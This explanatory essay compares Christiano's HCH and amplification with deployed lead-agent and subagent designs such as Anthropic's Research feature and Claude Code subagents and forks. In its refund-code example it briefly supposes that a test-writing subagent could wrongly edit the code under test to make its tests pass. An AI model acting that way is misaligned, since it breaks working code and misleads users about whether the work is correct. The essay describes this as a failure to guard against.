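# Lead agents and subagents in deployed AI systems, compared with HCH

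## What HCH is, and what a lead agent with subagents does

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised process for answering questions. A person answers with the help of a machine, and the machine answers exactly as that person would if they had the same machine to help them. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) described it in *Humans Consulting HCH*, first posted on 29 January 2016. He offered it as the best way he knew to specify a human's "enlightened judgment" precisely, but admitted that it had plenty of problems. Nobody can build HCH as written, because it needs an endless supply of copies of one person.

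Since 2025, several AI products have shared a similar design. A language model receives a task, splits it up, gives the pieces to other running instances of a language model, and writes its answer from what they return. Engineers call the first instance the lead agent, or orchestrator, and the others subagents. This design resembles HCH, but the systems may be rough approximations of HCH or just ordinary tool use, done in parallel and managed by a lead agent. Which description fits depends on details that this outline leaves out.

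### Hugh and his machine

In Christiano's description of HCH, a person named Hugh has a machine that takes questions and returns the answers Hugh would give if he had the machine. When Hugh consults it, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. The process forms a tree. Hugh is at the root with the original question, and each question he asks the machine starts a branch with another Hugh at the end. A worker in such a tree, human or model, is a node that receives a question and returns an answer.

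Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* illustrates the tree with the multiplication 351 × 5019. Ought is a research organisation that ran experiments on breaking questions into parts. In the example, the worker, H, is a person who has 15 minutes for a short task. Instead of doing the long multiplication herself, she asks for 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019, and each question goes to a separate copy of her.

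```
351 × 5019 ?          answer: 1,761,669
├── 300 × 5019 ?      answer: 1,505,700
├── 50 × 5019 ?       answer:   250,950
└── 1 × 5019 ?        answer:     5,019
```

The parent only chooses the split and adds up the three results. The copy with 300 × 5019 sees only that question, and she can answer it directly or split it again, perhaps by asking for 3 × 5019 and putting two zeros on the end. The copy with 1 × 5019 has nothing to split, so she answers directly, which makes her a base case, a node that doesn't delegate. If the copy with 50 × 5019 drops a zero and returns 25,095, the parent's total comes to 1,535,814, and she will pass it up as the answer unless she checks the size of the parts. Ought makes the general point that one wrong reply in the middle of the tree can spoil the result if the people who use that reply aren't careful.

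Ought also has a compact notation for all this. It writes f(x, n) for a method that solves a task x with at most n calls to the human worker. The simplest method hands over the task and returns whatever H replies:

f(x, n) = H(x)

Another method uses a chain of workers, each of whom reads the previous worker's partial answer and improves on it. With three calls it looks like this, where the numbers count the calls still to come and "init" is the blank starting note:

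f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The tree needs a different formula, because now H can make calls of her own while she works:

f(x, n) = H(x, H limited to n calls)

HCH is the case where n is unbounded. Any real system has a finite n, and its designers have to decide how to allocate the calls.

They also have to decide whether the clock runs while a person waits for a reply. In HCH as defined, the machine replies at once. If replies took real time, the person at the top would spend her 15 minutes waiting. For experiments with real people, Ought preferred to stop the clock and have a different worker continue from the written workspace after each reply. Any thoughts the first worker hadn't written down would be lost, which Ought considered acceptable so long as people could leave notes.

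Readers of Christiano's post asked how the recursion ends. Richard Kennaway pointed out that a perfect copy of Hugh must do what Hugh does, so if Hugh hands his question to the machine, the copy will too, and nobody will ever answer it. Vaniver replied that this is a problem only if Hugh passes the question on unchanged. A sensible Hugh answers what he can and splits the rest into smaller questions. Each copy then gets a different question from its parent's, so it can act differently while following the same habits.

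Christiano had worked through a cleaner case in an earlier post, *implementing our considered judgment*. To find out whether White wins from some position in chess, he would go through White's moves and ask, for each one, whether White still wins with Black to play. Each of those questions breaks up in the same way until a position is checkmate. But chess positions can repeat, and if the questions go in a circle, they never reach a base case and the definition doesn't settle the answer. When a commenter, cousin_it, raised this, Christiano agreed that if the questions aren't well-founded (if a chain of them can go on forever), more than one pattern of answers satisfies the definition. Some of those patterns are unpleasant, and his own earlier example was an answer that works like a virus, so that whoever reads it gives it as their answer too.

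How much a finite tree could achieve is guesswork. cousin_it proposed a tree with ten levels, in which each person has a day to think and can ask ten questions. That comes to about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years, but no one works on the problem for more than a day. Christiano guessed that such a tree might get from no calculus to general relativity if its members could also pass around pointers to data, though he conceded that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. They disagree about factored cognition, the hypothesis that hard thinking can be split into pieces small enough for short-lived workers. If the hypothesis is false, adding more copies of Hugh won't make up for how little each can learn in a day.

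### Weak HCH and strong HCH

The tree described so far is weak HCH, in which copies only pass questions down and answers up. In strong HCH, the copies can also message each other and use a shared memory. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Alex Zhu's account of Christiano's views, which Christiano endorsed as reasonable, says that most people who write "HCH" mean weak HCH, while Christiano came to mean strong HCH.

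Ought's route from one to the other is more concrete. It starts with pointers, which are short labels that stand for data without showing it. Suppose a worker has 15 minutes to sort a list of a million items. The list is too long to give her, let alone for her to read. With a pointer, she can look at a few entries and give her copies pointers to other parts of the list. This is a modest addition. Pointers to agents are a bigger one, since a parent who has had one reply can then send the same copy a follow-up, or pass the pointer to another agent, who can also question that copy.

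The added channels expand what the tree can compute in theory. Evan Hubinger (2020), in *weak hch accesses exp*, proved that amplification, the training method built around HCH, reaches the complexity class EXP when the tree is weak. EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in time exponential in the length of the input. With strong HCH, the same method reaches R, which contains every problem that a computer can decide. The proofs assume ideal training, so they concern what each design permits in principle. Zhu's FAQ gives the example of a tree that has to build a rocket when nobody in it knows calculus. Weak HCH would struggle because each copy passes on only the answer it returns, whereas a shared memory would let learning accumulate.

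As long as everything flows through the parent, Ought can state a node's duty in one line: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." But with shared memory, a node can change something that distant parts of the tree rely on, and it is much less clear what good behaviour for that node would be.

### Why Christiano proposed it

HCH started from the problem of making machines do what their owner wants. Someone with a function that returned the right answer to any question could ask it what the machine should do next and have the machine do that. In *implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano tried to define "the right answer" in terms of an improved version of his own judgment. The answer to a complicated question depends on the answers to other questions, so it would help to have the right answers to those first. For example, how long a flight takes depends on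 the weather, congestion at the destination and the competence of the crew, which depends on each of its members.

So he imagines he has a few days, all his usual tools, and an oracle J that gives him his considered judgment on any other question. R[J] is the way he ends up answering questions when he can call J. If J = R[J], more of this reflection changes nothing, and J is his considered judgment. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, if J may randomize its answers. HCH is a more memorable name for the same construction.

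Christiano himself questioned whether the fixed point deserves trust. He gave the example of a 4-year-old, whose considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction. He hoped that adults are past some threshold. They know to ask "How should I approach this question?", and a few days gives them time to use the answer. That seems plausible for mathematics but less certain for politics.

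HCH also serves as the ideal for a training method that alternates between two steps. In amplification, a person or model splits questions among copies of the current model, which act as assistants, and gives better answers than the model gives alone. In distillation, engineers train a single model to give those better answers directly. Copies of the new model then become the assistants for the next round. If training lost nothing, the answers would approach those of HCH over successive rounds. In practice, the learning algorithm limits how good the answers can be, so Christiano defined separate versions for particular kinds of algorithm, HCHᴾ for predictors and max-HCHᴬ for reinforcement learners.

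This scheme never builds the deep tree. Each round has a single layer of delegation, and the distilled model is a neural network that need not split questions internally. The training ties the method to HCH, because each model learns to reproduce the answers of a team whose members learned from an earlier team. This matters for comparisons with deployed agents because a shallow tree could approximate HCH if its models had the right training history, and a deep tree could fail to.

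In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that the scheme had "a lot of free variables". Each of Christiano's replies seemed to him to solve one problem by making another worse, and he could not see any single setting of the variables that would make the whole scheme work.

### What a lead agent does

A large language model is a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. On its own it can only produce more text. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop until it decides its task is done. The tools are programs that do things like search the web, open a file or run a test. The model writes a request in a fixed format, the software around it, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the result and writes its next request. *The End of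 Consensus Research?* (2026), which gives the coding agents Codex, Claude Code and Cursor Agent as examples, says the loop lets a model gather information it lacked at the start and correct its mistakes from feedback. Changing the harness while keeping the model fixed can produce a sixfold gap in performance on the same benchmark.

Apart from what it learned in training, a model can use only the text in its context window, which has a maximum size. The user's request, every tool request and every result have to fit in that window. An agent that works alone for hours is much like Ought's chain of workers, in which each step starts from the notes so far and adds to them. The notes grow, and much of what they contain is no longer useful.

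Subagents partly remedy this. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) defines a subagent as a separate agent with a fresh context that "solves a single problem and provides the answer back to the parent". Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives an example of when one is useful. While Claude Code is building a new feature, side questions keep coming up, such as how an existing service handles logins, where the shared function for formatting dates is, and whether the design system already has a component close to the one the feature needs. The lead agent could look into all of this itself, but everything it read would stay in its context window and add noise to the main job.

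In Claude Code, the lead agent delegates each side question with a separate call to a tool named Agent, according to Anthropic's documentation. Every call includes a brief, the message that tells the subagent what to do. The harness then starts another instance of Claude with its own context window, and that instance runs its own loop of searching and reading. When it finishes, it writes a report. Only the report goes back to the lead agent, as the result of the tool call, much as the contents of a file would. The subagent's searches and wrong turns stay out of the lead agent's context window. Anthropic compares subagents to browser tabs, where you can follow a tangent without losing the main thread.

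Users can also define their own subagents. Each is a text file with a name, a description, a list of permitted tools, a choice of model and a system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions the subagent starts with. The documentation's example reviews code and suggests improvements. Such a subagent is designed as a specialist and may have fewer tools than the agent that calls it.

### Five questions for a comparison

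There seems to be no published comparison of deployed agents with HCH, so the questions below come from HCH's definition. Each is about whether a running system has a particular property of Hugh's machine.

1. Does a subagent have its parent's full powers, including the power to delegate? The machine imitates Hugh *with* the machine. A copy who can't consult anyone is a different and weaker thing, and if all the copies are like that, the tree ends after one layer however hard the question is.

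2. Does it know only the question it received? The copy working on 50 × 5019 has no idea that 351 comes into it. She does have everything Hugh knows in general, as a subagent has everything its model learned in training. In weak HCH the question is the only thing that passes from parent to copy. In strong HCH the copy may also follow pointers or write to other nodes, so a subagent with access to shared files isn't automatically a departure.

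3. Does delegation stop because the question is simple, or because of a limit? Hugh stops when he can answer. A limit on depth or on calls stops him whether he can answer or not. Ought's f(x, n) has a limit built in and still counts as an approximation, so the thing to find out is how often the limit cuts off a question that needed further splitting.

4. Does only an answer return, for the parent to compose? A subagent with tools can edit files or send messages while it works, and those changes last whatever its report contains. Weak HCH has nothing of the kind. It also leaves the combining to the parent, who has to make one answer out of several, as the parent in the multiplication did when she added.

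5. Is each node a person, or a stand-in for the judgment to be extended? Hugh's tree is worth having because it is Hugh all the way down. The assistants in amplification are models, but they stand in for a person, since their training goes back to that person's answers.

A system could do well on the first four and fail the last. It would then have HCH's structure without serving HCH's purpose, which was to extend a particular person's judgment.

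### A manager with tools, or Hugh with his machine

One reason to call these systems a manager with tools is that the lead agent starts a subagent through a tool call, with the tool listed alongside web search and file reading. Only the lead agent has the user's request. It decides what to find out and writes the answer, while the subagents gather information. Some designs make this division of labour explicit. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) describes a research system that answers questions by search. Its lead model is prompted to break the question into requests for single facts and must not pass on the original question, even lightly reworded. The lead must also do the final reasoning and decide when there is enough evidence. A search subagent in that system could not take over the lead's job. Commercial products have similar inequalities. In an October 2025 note quoted by Willison,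 Catherine Wu, the product manager for Claude Code, wrote that the smaller model Haiku 4.5 now powered the subagent that explores a user's code, while Sonnet 4.5 remained the default elsewhere.

On this view, a lead agent gains only parallel work and uncluttered context windows from using subagents. A programmer who runs three searches at once finishes sooner, but she isn't consulting copies of herself, and it would be odd to explain her speed with a theory of idealised judgment.

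But the machine is a tool to Hugh too. In Christiano's earlier version, the oracle is a black box that reads one file and writes another, and Hugh calls it from his computer like any other command. He also uses programs he has written, consults friends and runs experiments. So the fact that a tool call starts a subagent doesn't settle whether the system resembles HCH. That depends on what the call starts, which in Claude Code is, by Anthropic's own definition, "an isolated Claude instance".

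The rule against passing on the whole question also does little to distinguish a lead agent from a node in HCH, because Vaniver's reply to Kennaway amounts to the same rule. A Hugh who forwards his question unchanged creates an endless chain of Hughs in which no work gets done. A lead agent that seems to be keeping the important part for itself, as a manager might, may only be doing what any node must do for the recursion to end.

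Language models also suit HCH better than people do. Ought had to give up on exact copies, because nobody can store a person's state of mind and resume from it several times. But any number of model instances can run on the same weights, and an instance's work in progress is text, which a harness can save and reload. Several research systems from 2026 make use of this. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) uses "recursive" only for systems whose children are instances of the same policy, so that every node runs on the same weights, and *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trains a single model shared across the whole tree. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer and Paul (2026) study trees in which every node is a full agent that can plan, run code and use files, whereas earlier work had recursed over bare model calls. They trace the pattern to production coding agents that already write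 code to start large numbers of subagents. The lead agent in such a tree has the same role as Hugh at the root of HCH, since it splits the question, waits for the replies and combines them.

The two readings differ over whether the subagent could have been the lead agent if it had received the user's request, which anyone can check for a given system. The answer is no for the search subagent in *Think Big, Search Small*, and close to yes for a tree with the same model and tools at every node.

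Even there, the human in HCH is missing, because a tree of Claudes extends Claude's judgment and Christiano wanted to extend a person's. Someone who favours the HCH reading can reply that amplification also puts models at the nodes, and that today's models learned from what people wrote and approved of. That answers only part of the objection. Amplification starts from one person's answers and is supposed to preserve the link to them through every round of training. General training on human text and ratings gives a model many people's habits, so there is no particular person whose considered judgment the tree could be said to compute.

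## Anthropic's Research system, followed through one query

Since April 2025, Anthropic's chatbot Claude has had a feature called Research. When a user switches it on and asks a question, Claude searches the web and any connected email or documents, then writes a long answer with links to its sources. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a blog post of 13 June, is the main account of how this works. Anthropic also published the prompts for each kind of agent. ArthurChiao (2025) kept a copy of them with *Anthropic 是如何构建 Multi-Agent Research 系统的*, a Chinese translation of the post, in case Anthropic edits the originals.

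One query in the post asks for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*, by theaiengineer, counts 65 such companies. A single Claude agent failed to find the answer with slow, sequential searches, but a lead agent with subagents found it. Anthropic has not published a log of that run, so this walk-through applies the general workflow and the prompts to the query. The numbers of subagents and rounds are estimates based on the prompts, and the real run may have differed.

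### The lead agent makes a plan

The lead agent first sorts the query into one of three categories set by Anthropic. A "straightforward" query, such as the population of Tokyo, needs one focused search. A "depth-first" query, such as what caused the 2008 financial crisis, is a single question that benefits from several perspectives. A "breadth-first" query breaks into separate questions that different agents can research independently. The board-members query is clearly breadth-first. The prompt includes a similar example, finding the birthplaces and ages of all the Fortune 500 chief executives, and suggests ten subagents with 50 executives each.

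But the lead agent can't assign companies to subagents until it knows which ones they are. Anthropic's instructions cover this in another example, a comparison of tax systems in the EU. The lead agent first sends one subagent to fetch the list of member countries. It then decides what to compare and runs four subagents at once, each with a different region of Europe. For the board members, the lead agent would send one subagent to fetch the current list of 65 companies, and then a larger group to look up the boards.

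The lead agent saves its plan to a memory outside its context window. The window holds 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the harness cuts off anything beyond that. Without a saved copy, the lead agent could have found 40 boards and have no record of how it planned to find the other 25. The plan works like the notes in Ought's chain of workers, except that the lead agent writes it for itself to read later. Anthropic doesn't describe subagents reading the plan, so this memory isn't the shared memory of strong HCH.

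The lead agent then decides how many subagents to use. The prompt recommends one for a simple query, two or three for a standard one, three to five for a medium one and five to ten for a very complex one, with a maximum of 20 unless more are strictly necessary. According to the post, the lead agent typically runs three to five in parallel. Anthropic added rules like these because agents are bad at judging how much effort a task deserves, and early versions started 50 subagents for simple queries.

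Some arithmetic suggests that five would be too few here. They would have 13 companies each. The harness terminates any subagent that makes more than 20 tool calls, and Anthropic asks subagents to start finishing at around 15. It also wants them to follow up a web search by opening the full page, which comes to two calls per company, or 26 for 13 companies. With ten subagents, each would have six or seven companies and need 12 to 14 calls. So the lead agent would have to use about ten subagents or plan on several rounds, unless some pages list many boards at once. (The subagent's prompt is inconsistent about its own budget. One passage allows up to 15 calls for very difficult tasks, and a later one advises against more than ten.)

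### The subagents search

The lead agent gives each subagent a brief, which Anthropic wants to include an objective, a format for the results, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits on the task. At first Anthropic let the lead agent write short briefs, such as an instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, and the results were poor. One subagent looked into the 2021 car chip shortage while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

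The board-members query is easier to divide than the chip-shortage query. A brief can list seven companies and ask for all the current directors of each, which makes it clear which companies are left to other subagents. It can also point the subagent to the companies' investor relations pages and their filings with the US securities regulator. Anthropic recommends both sources in its sample brief about chip manufacturers.

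The subagent then plans its own work and sets itself a budget of tool calls. Anthropic tells it to keep its search queries under five words and fairly broad, because agents tend to write long, specific queries that return few results. After each result, the subagent considers how good the source is, what is still missing and what to search for next. It can run two or more searches at once.

Much of the subagent's prompt is about judging sources. Anthropic warns it about news aggregators, marketing language, unnamed sources and predictions presented as facts. These warnings came from tests in which people noticed that early agents kept choosing content farms, sites that mass-produce pages to rank highly in search engines, over better sources such as academic papers and personal blogs. For a list of directors, the danger is an out-of-date page. Suppose one of the seven companies has just completed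 a merger, and its last annual filing names nine directors, but a newer press release announces that two of them are leaving. The subagent should prefer the more recent and more reliable source. If it still can't reconcile the two, Anthropic tells it to include the conflicting information in its report for the lead agent to resolve.

A subagent apparently can't start agents of its own. Anthropic never states this outright, but nothing in the prompts or the post gives a subagent a way to do so. The lead agent starts subagents with a tool called `run_blocking_subagent`, which appears in the lead agent's prompt but not in the subagent's. The tools in the subagent's prompt search the web, open pages, look through the user's files, email and calendar, run calculations and submit the finished report. The lead agent can't redirect a subagent once it has started. Subagents also can't coordinate with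 each other, so if two of them come across the same merger from opposite sides, neither will find out from the other.

Anthropic may have deliberately kept subagents from messaging each other. It lists "distracting each other with excessive updates" among the faults of its early agents, so some earlier version apparently let agents send each other messages. The system in the post passes only briefs down and reports up, as weak HCH does.

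### Another round, then the report

The lead agent waits for all the subagents in a group to finish, so one slow search can hold up the whole system. Anthropic acknowledges this bottleneck. In the prompt, it advises the lead agent to analyse earlier results while it waits, but the agent can't have much opportunity to do that if the tool blocks it.

When the reports are in, the lead agent combines them and decides whether it needs more research. Say it now has 61 complete boards, three that a subagent didn't reach and one with conflicting sources. It can start new subagents for those four companies or change its approach, and repeat this as often as it thinks worthwhile. Anthropic tells it to stop when further research brings diminishing returns and it can give a "good enough" answer. That advice suits an open-ended question, but here it could lead the agent to stop too early. The user asked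 for all the board members, so an answer with 61 boards out of 65 is wrong even if the last four take a lot of effort to find.

The lead agent writes the final answer itself. In its prompt, Anthropic forbids it to delegate the writing to a subagent and tells it to leave out all citations.

A separate citation agent adds the citations. The harness gives it the finished text and the documents found during the research, and the agent marks which source supports each claim. It must leave everything else unchanged, including the spaces. A check compares its output with the original, and the harness rejects the output if there is any other change. So if the lead agent has included a director who left the board a year ago, the citation agent can leave the name uncited but can't delete it.

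### The same query in HCH

A person in HCH could treat the query in much the same way. Hugh would ask for the list of companies, and when he had it, he would ask a separate question about each board. Most of the copies would look up the names and answer. The copy who got the company with the merger might split her question again:

```
Who sits on the board of each IT company in the S&P 500?
├── Which companies are they?
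├── Who sits on the board of company 1?
├── Who sits on the board of company 2?   (sources conflict)
│   ├── Who was on it at the last annual filing?
│   └── Who has joined or left since then?
├── ...
└── Who sits on the board of company 65?
```

In Anthropic's system, the work might go like this:

```
Lead agent: makes a plan and saves it
├── Round 1: one subagent     finds the list of 65 companies
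├── Round 2: ten subagents    look up six or seven boards each
└── Round 3: one subagent     returns to company 2
Lead agent: writes the answer
Citation agent: adds the sources
```

The most obvious difference is depth. Hugh's copy deals with the merger where it comes up, and Hugh receives a list of directors without learning that there was a difficulty. A subagent that finds the same merger can only work on it alone within its 20 tool calls or report the conflict to the lead agent. If it reports the conflict, the lead agent has to understand the problem, write a new brief and start another subagent that has no access to what the previous one read.

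The repeated rounds partly make up for this. HCH allows them too, since Hugh can read one answer before he asks his next question, and here he has to do so to get the list of companies. But in HCH every copy can do the same, whereas in Anthropic's system only the lead agent can start a new round. The lead agent can imitate a deeper tree by handling the lower levels itself, one round after another. That works well enough for a query with four hard cases. If all 65 companies had complicated boards, however, every complication would have to pass through the lead agent's context window, which a deeper tree is meant to avoid.

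The two systems also split the question into pieces of different sizes. Extra copies of Hugh use no resources, so he may as well have one for each company. Anthropic tells its lead agent to prefer a few capable subagents over many narrow ones, because each subagent adds overhead. So each subagent gets six or seven boards, although the question divides naturally into 65 parts.

Any of Hugh's copies could have taken the original question, but Anthropic also gives its agents different jobs. It prompts the lead agent to plan, delegate and combine results, and to leave substantial research to the subagents. The subagent's prompt covers searching and has no instructions for dividing a task. Anthropic does call each subagent "a fully capable researcher", and for simple queries it asks the lead agent to treat its one subagent as an equal. But a subagent that received the board-members query directly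 would have to look up all 65 boards alone, much like the single agent that failed. In the version that Anthropic tested, the lead agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and the subagents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

Anthropic's lead agent must start at least one subagent for every query, however simple, to make sure that sources get gathered. This rule would make little sense for Hugh, who answers an easy question himself because passing it on unchanged would start the endless chain that Kennaway pointed out. Anthropic's lead agent can safely pass on a question about the population of Tokyo almost word for word, because its subagents can't delegate and are therefore always base cases.

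The citation agent has no counterpart in the HCH tree. Hugh might ask each copy to return its sources along with the names, and the sources would then reach the root with the answers. In Anthropic's system, the citation step always runs after the lead agent's answer. The lead agent doesn't write a brief for the citation agent, and the citation agent's output goes to the user without returning to the lead agent.

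This query is easy to divide because the directors of one company seldom have any bearing on those of another, so the subagents lose little by working separately. Anthropic reports a gain of 90.2% over a single agent on its internal evaluation, but says that systems like this are a poor fit for work in which the agents must share context or depend on each other's results, such as most coding tasks.

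### What has changed since 2025

Anthropic has documented little about Research since the post. An early version of its help page, *Using Research on Claude*, called the feature a beta. The current version, *Use research on Claude*, drops that label and describes searches that build on each other, but doesn't mention subagents. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), which run from August 2025 to 12 November 2026, contain no entry about Research itself. So the lead agent may still work as it did in June 2025, or Anthropic may have rebuilt it without announcing the change.

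Some changes elsewhere in Claude affect parts of the 2025 design. In November 2025 Anthropic began automatically summarising the earlier messages of a chat as it approaches its limit. In February 2026 it released Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a million-token context window in beta. If Research has these improvements, the lead agent is less likely to lose its plan. Anthropic also removed Claude Opus 4 from the choice of models in January 2026, so the lead agent almost certainly runs on a newer model.

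In the 2025 post, Anthropic expected that agents would eventually work asynchronously, with the lead agent continuing to work while its subagents search instead of waiting for them. It tested this for the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, using BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. *An autopsy of Claude Code's deep research*, by the lecturer Nikola Balić, reports that a lead agent that waited for all its subagents was slower and used more tokens than either of two designs without the wait. Each round took as long as its slowest subagent, and each new subagent had to use tokens to learn the background again. According to Agentpedia, the asynchronous subagents also had the highest score. These were tests of a model and don't show that Anthropic has made the same change to Research.

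Anthropic has built a second research tool with a different structure, the `/deep-research` command in Claude Code. Anthropic describes it as a built-in workflow that removes claims that fail a cross-check. Balić had Claude Code reconstruct the workflow from its own program file, in version 2.1.170. One agent splits the question into five angles: broad, technical, recent, contrarian and practitioner. Five agents then search one angle each, without seeing each other's results. The workflow keeps at most 15 sources and extracts claims from them. For each claim the workflow checks, three more agents try to refute it, and the workflow drops the claim if two of them reject it. A final agent writes up the remaining claims.

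The workflow goes through these steps only once. Balić tried it on a question about two ways of adapting language models. The run took about 13 minutes and used 98 agents, 75 of them to check claims. The finished report included a caveat that the evidence on the largest models was thin. Research's lead agent could have started another round of searches, but this workflow could not return to the search stage.

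This workflow would suit the board-members query poorly. The query needs 65 separate lookups, which five angles on the whole question don't provide. Fifteen sources could cover 65 boards only if someone had already compiled most of the list. The workflow is also further from HCH than Research is, even though it uses many more agents. Hugh and the lead agent in Research both look at a question and decide how to divide it, but in `/deep-research`, Anthropic's programmers made most of that decision before the user asked anything.

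## What a subagent knows when it works

In Anthropic's Research feature, a subagent starts with its standing instructions and a brief. That is enough for the board-members query, but programming is harder to divide. A new function has to fit the rest of the program, and the user and the lead agent may have spent an hour deciding how it should. Claude Code can pass information like that to a subagent in several ways. Some leave the subagent about as isolated as the copy who sees only 50 × 5019, and others remove most of the isolation.

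### What a fresh subagent starts with

According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, an ordinary subagent in Claude Code sees none of the user's conversation with the lead agent and none of the files the lead agent has read. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for programmers who build applications on Claude Code, advises putting every file path, error message and decision the subagent needs into the brief, because the lead agent passes on nothing else.

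The harness gives the subagent some text that the parent doesn't write. This includes the subagent's own system prompt, which replaces the one Claude Code gives the lead agent, and a few facts about its surroundings, such as which folder it is working in. The subagent usually also gets the project's instruction files, text files most often named CLAUDE.md, in which a user, team or company writes standing rules, such as how to run the tests. The harness adds a snapshot from Git, the program that keeps the history of the code, showing the state of the repository when the subagent starts. If the subagent's definition lists any skills (prepared instructions for a particular kind of work), it gets their full text too.

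Two of the built-in subagents, Explore and Plan, start without the instruction files and the Git snapshot, which keeps them fast and cheap. Explore searches code, and Plan gathers background for a plan. Anthropic argues that most rules needn't reach a subagent, because the lead agent still has them when it reads the report. That works for a rule about coding style if the lead agent will write the code, but less well for a rule about where to look. Suppose a team ignores `vendor/`, a folder of other people's code. A subagent that doesn't know this may describe a function from that folder, and the lead agent may not notice where the function came from. Anthropic advises restating such a rule when delegating.

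A fresh subagent also has no tool for asking the user questions. If the brief leaves out a decision, the subagent has to work it out from the files, guess, or message another agent.

So far this fits weak HCH, in which copies only pass questions down and answers up. Every copy of Hugh starts with what Hugh already knows, including his habits and preferences, and instruction files give a subagent the same kind of background. The brief corresponds to the question. The files on disk fit less clearly, because the parent may have changed them a minute ago, and a subagent that reads them can learn about the parent's work without being told about it in the brief.

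### Forks

A fork is a subagent that starts with a copy of its parent's whole conversation, along with the parent's system prompt, tools and model. The parent adds a task at the end, the fork works on it separately, and only the final result returns to the parent. Anthropic recommends a fork when any other subagent would need too much background, or when the user wants to try several approaches from the same starting point. A fork can also cost less than a fresh subagent that needs the same information, because its first request reuses text the model has already processed for the parent.

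Users can start a fork with the command `/subtask`. Claude has also been able to start forks on its own by default since version 2.1.232 in interactive terminal sessions and since version 2.1.302 elsewhere, including applications built with the SDK. Anthropic doesn't date either version, but both probably came out in the second half of 2026, since Balić took apart version 2.1.170 in an article from June 2026 or later. The lead agent can therefore choose for each task whether its subagent will know everything or only the brief.

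Copying the whole conversation to a subagent is compatible with weak HCH, which only restricts where messages can go, not how long a question can be. Hugh could write down everything he has read and thought so far, add a small question at the end, and give it all to the machine. His copy would then be in much the same position as a fork. Ought considered a related idea called "reflection", in which a worker can inspect the tree of workspaces, including the ones above her own. A worker unsure which unit to use could then find out why her parent needs the answer without asking.

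A fork starts with everything its parent had read, so it doesn't work from a small question alone. A tree made only of forks would therefore hardly test factored cognition.

Forks also bring back Kennaway's worry about copies that repeat each other forever. A fork has the user's original request in its context, so it might do what its parent did and fork again. The new task should make it behave differently, and the harness doesn't let a fork start another fork anyway.

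### One coding task, done both ways

Suppose a user has spent an hour with Claude Code changing how an online shop calculates refunds. The new code stores amounts in whole cents instead of decimal dollars. It rounds half cents up because the accounts department wants this. The output keeps an old field with the amount in dollars because the phone app still reads it. The lead agent tried changing some shared code called `Money`, broke the payroll system, and undid the change. An old gift card test fails for an unrelated reason. The user hasn't committed the new code yet.

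The lead agent now wants a subagent to write tests. It could send a one-line brief asking for unit tests for the refund changes. A fresh subagent could get surprisingly far with that. It could identify the changed files from the Git snapshot, compare them with the last commit, and learn how to run the tests from the instruction files.

The subagent could find out this way what changed, but not why. Half of $10.01 is 500.5 cents, which the new code rounds to 501. If the subagent checks the figure with Python's built-in rounding function, which rounds an exact half to the nearest even number, it will expect 500 and its test will fail. It then has to decide whether the test or the code is wrong, and if it can edit files, it may wrongly change the code. It may also delete the old dollar field as a leftover, or waste time on the gift-card test.

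A better brief would look something like this:

```
Write unit tests for the refund changes in shop/refunds.py.
The changes are not committed yet.

Amounts are now in whole cents. Half cents round up because the accounts department requires it, so half of $10.01 is 501 cents. The output must keep the old amount_dollars field because the phone app reads it.

Do not edit refunds.py or the shared Money class. If a test suggests that the code is wrong, report it and leave the code unchanged. Ignore test_gift_cards, which already fails for another reason.

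Report which cases you covered and any that fail.
```

All of this is easy to write once someone has thought of it. The lead agent's harder task is to pick, from an hour of conversation, the few facts a stranger would get wrong without being told. The agent has known about the rounding rule for most of the session, so the rule may no longer seem worth mentioning.

With a fork, the one-line request is enough. The fork already has the user's message about the accounts department and the record of the payroll failure, so the lead agent doesn't have to guess which of these will matter. The fork also inherits irrelevant material, such as pages of test output from the failed attempt, and the lead agent's mistakes. If the accounts department wanted half cents rounded up only on partial refunds, and the lead agent misread this as a rule for all refunds, the fork is likely to write tests that confirm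 the misreading.

Both kinds of subagent can end up with outdated information. The fork's copy of the conversation ends when the fork starts. If the user mentions five minutes later that the phone app no longer needs the dollar field, the fork won't get that update unless someone sends it a message.

Claude Code can give a subagent its own worktree, a separate copy of the repository, so that subagents don't overwrite each other's files. Unless the user chooses otherwise, Claude Code copies the project's default branch rather than the parent's current files, so the uncommitted refund code would be missing. Even the careful brief above would then describe changes that the subagent can't find.

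### Cognition's argument for sharing everything

The best-known case against fresh subagents is "Don't Build Multi-Agents", a June 2025 essay by Walden Yan, co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In his example, as summarised in *Cognition / Devin*, a lead agent divides the work of copying the mobile game Flappy Bird, giving the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first builds scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros., and the second makes a bird that doesn't look as if it belongs in a game. The lead agent then has to combine the work of two subagents that both misunderstood their tasks.

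*Context Engineering* (2025) quotes two principles that Yan drew from cases like this. The first is to share full traces, the complete record of what an agent has read and done, as well as individual messages. The second is that "actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results". Giving each subagent the user's original request isn't enough, because by the time the lead agent delegates, it has usually looked at files, asked the user questions and made choices that change what the request means, such as the rounding rule in the refund example.

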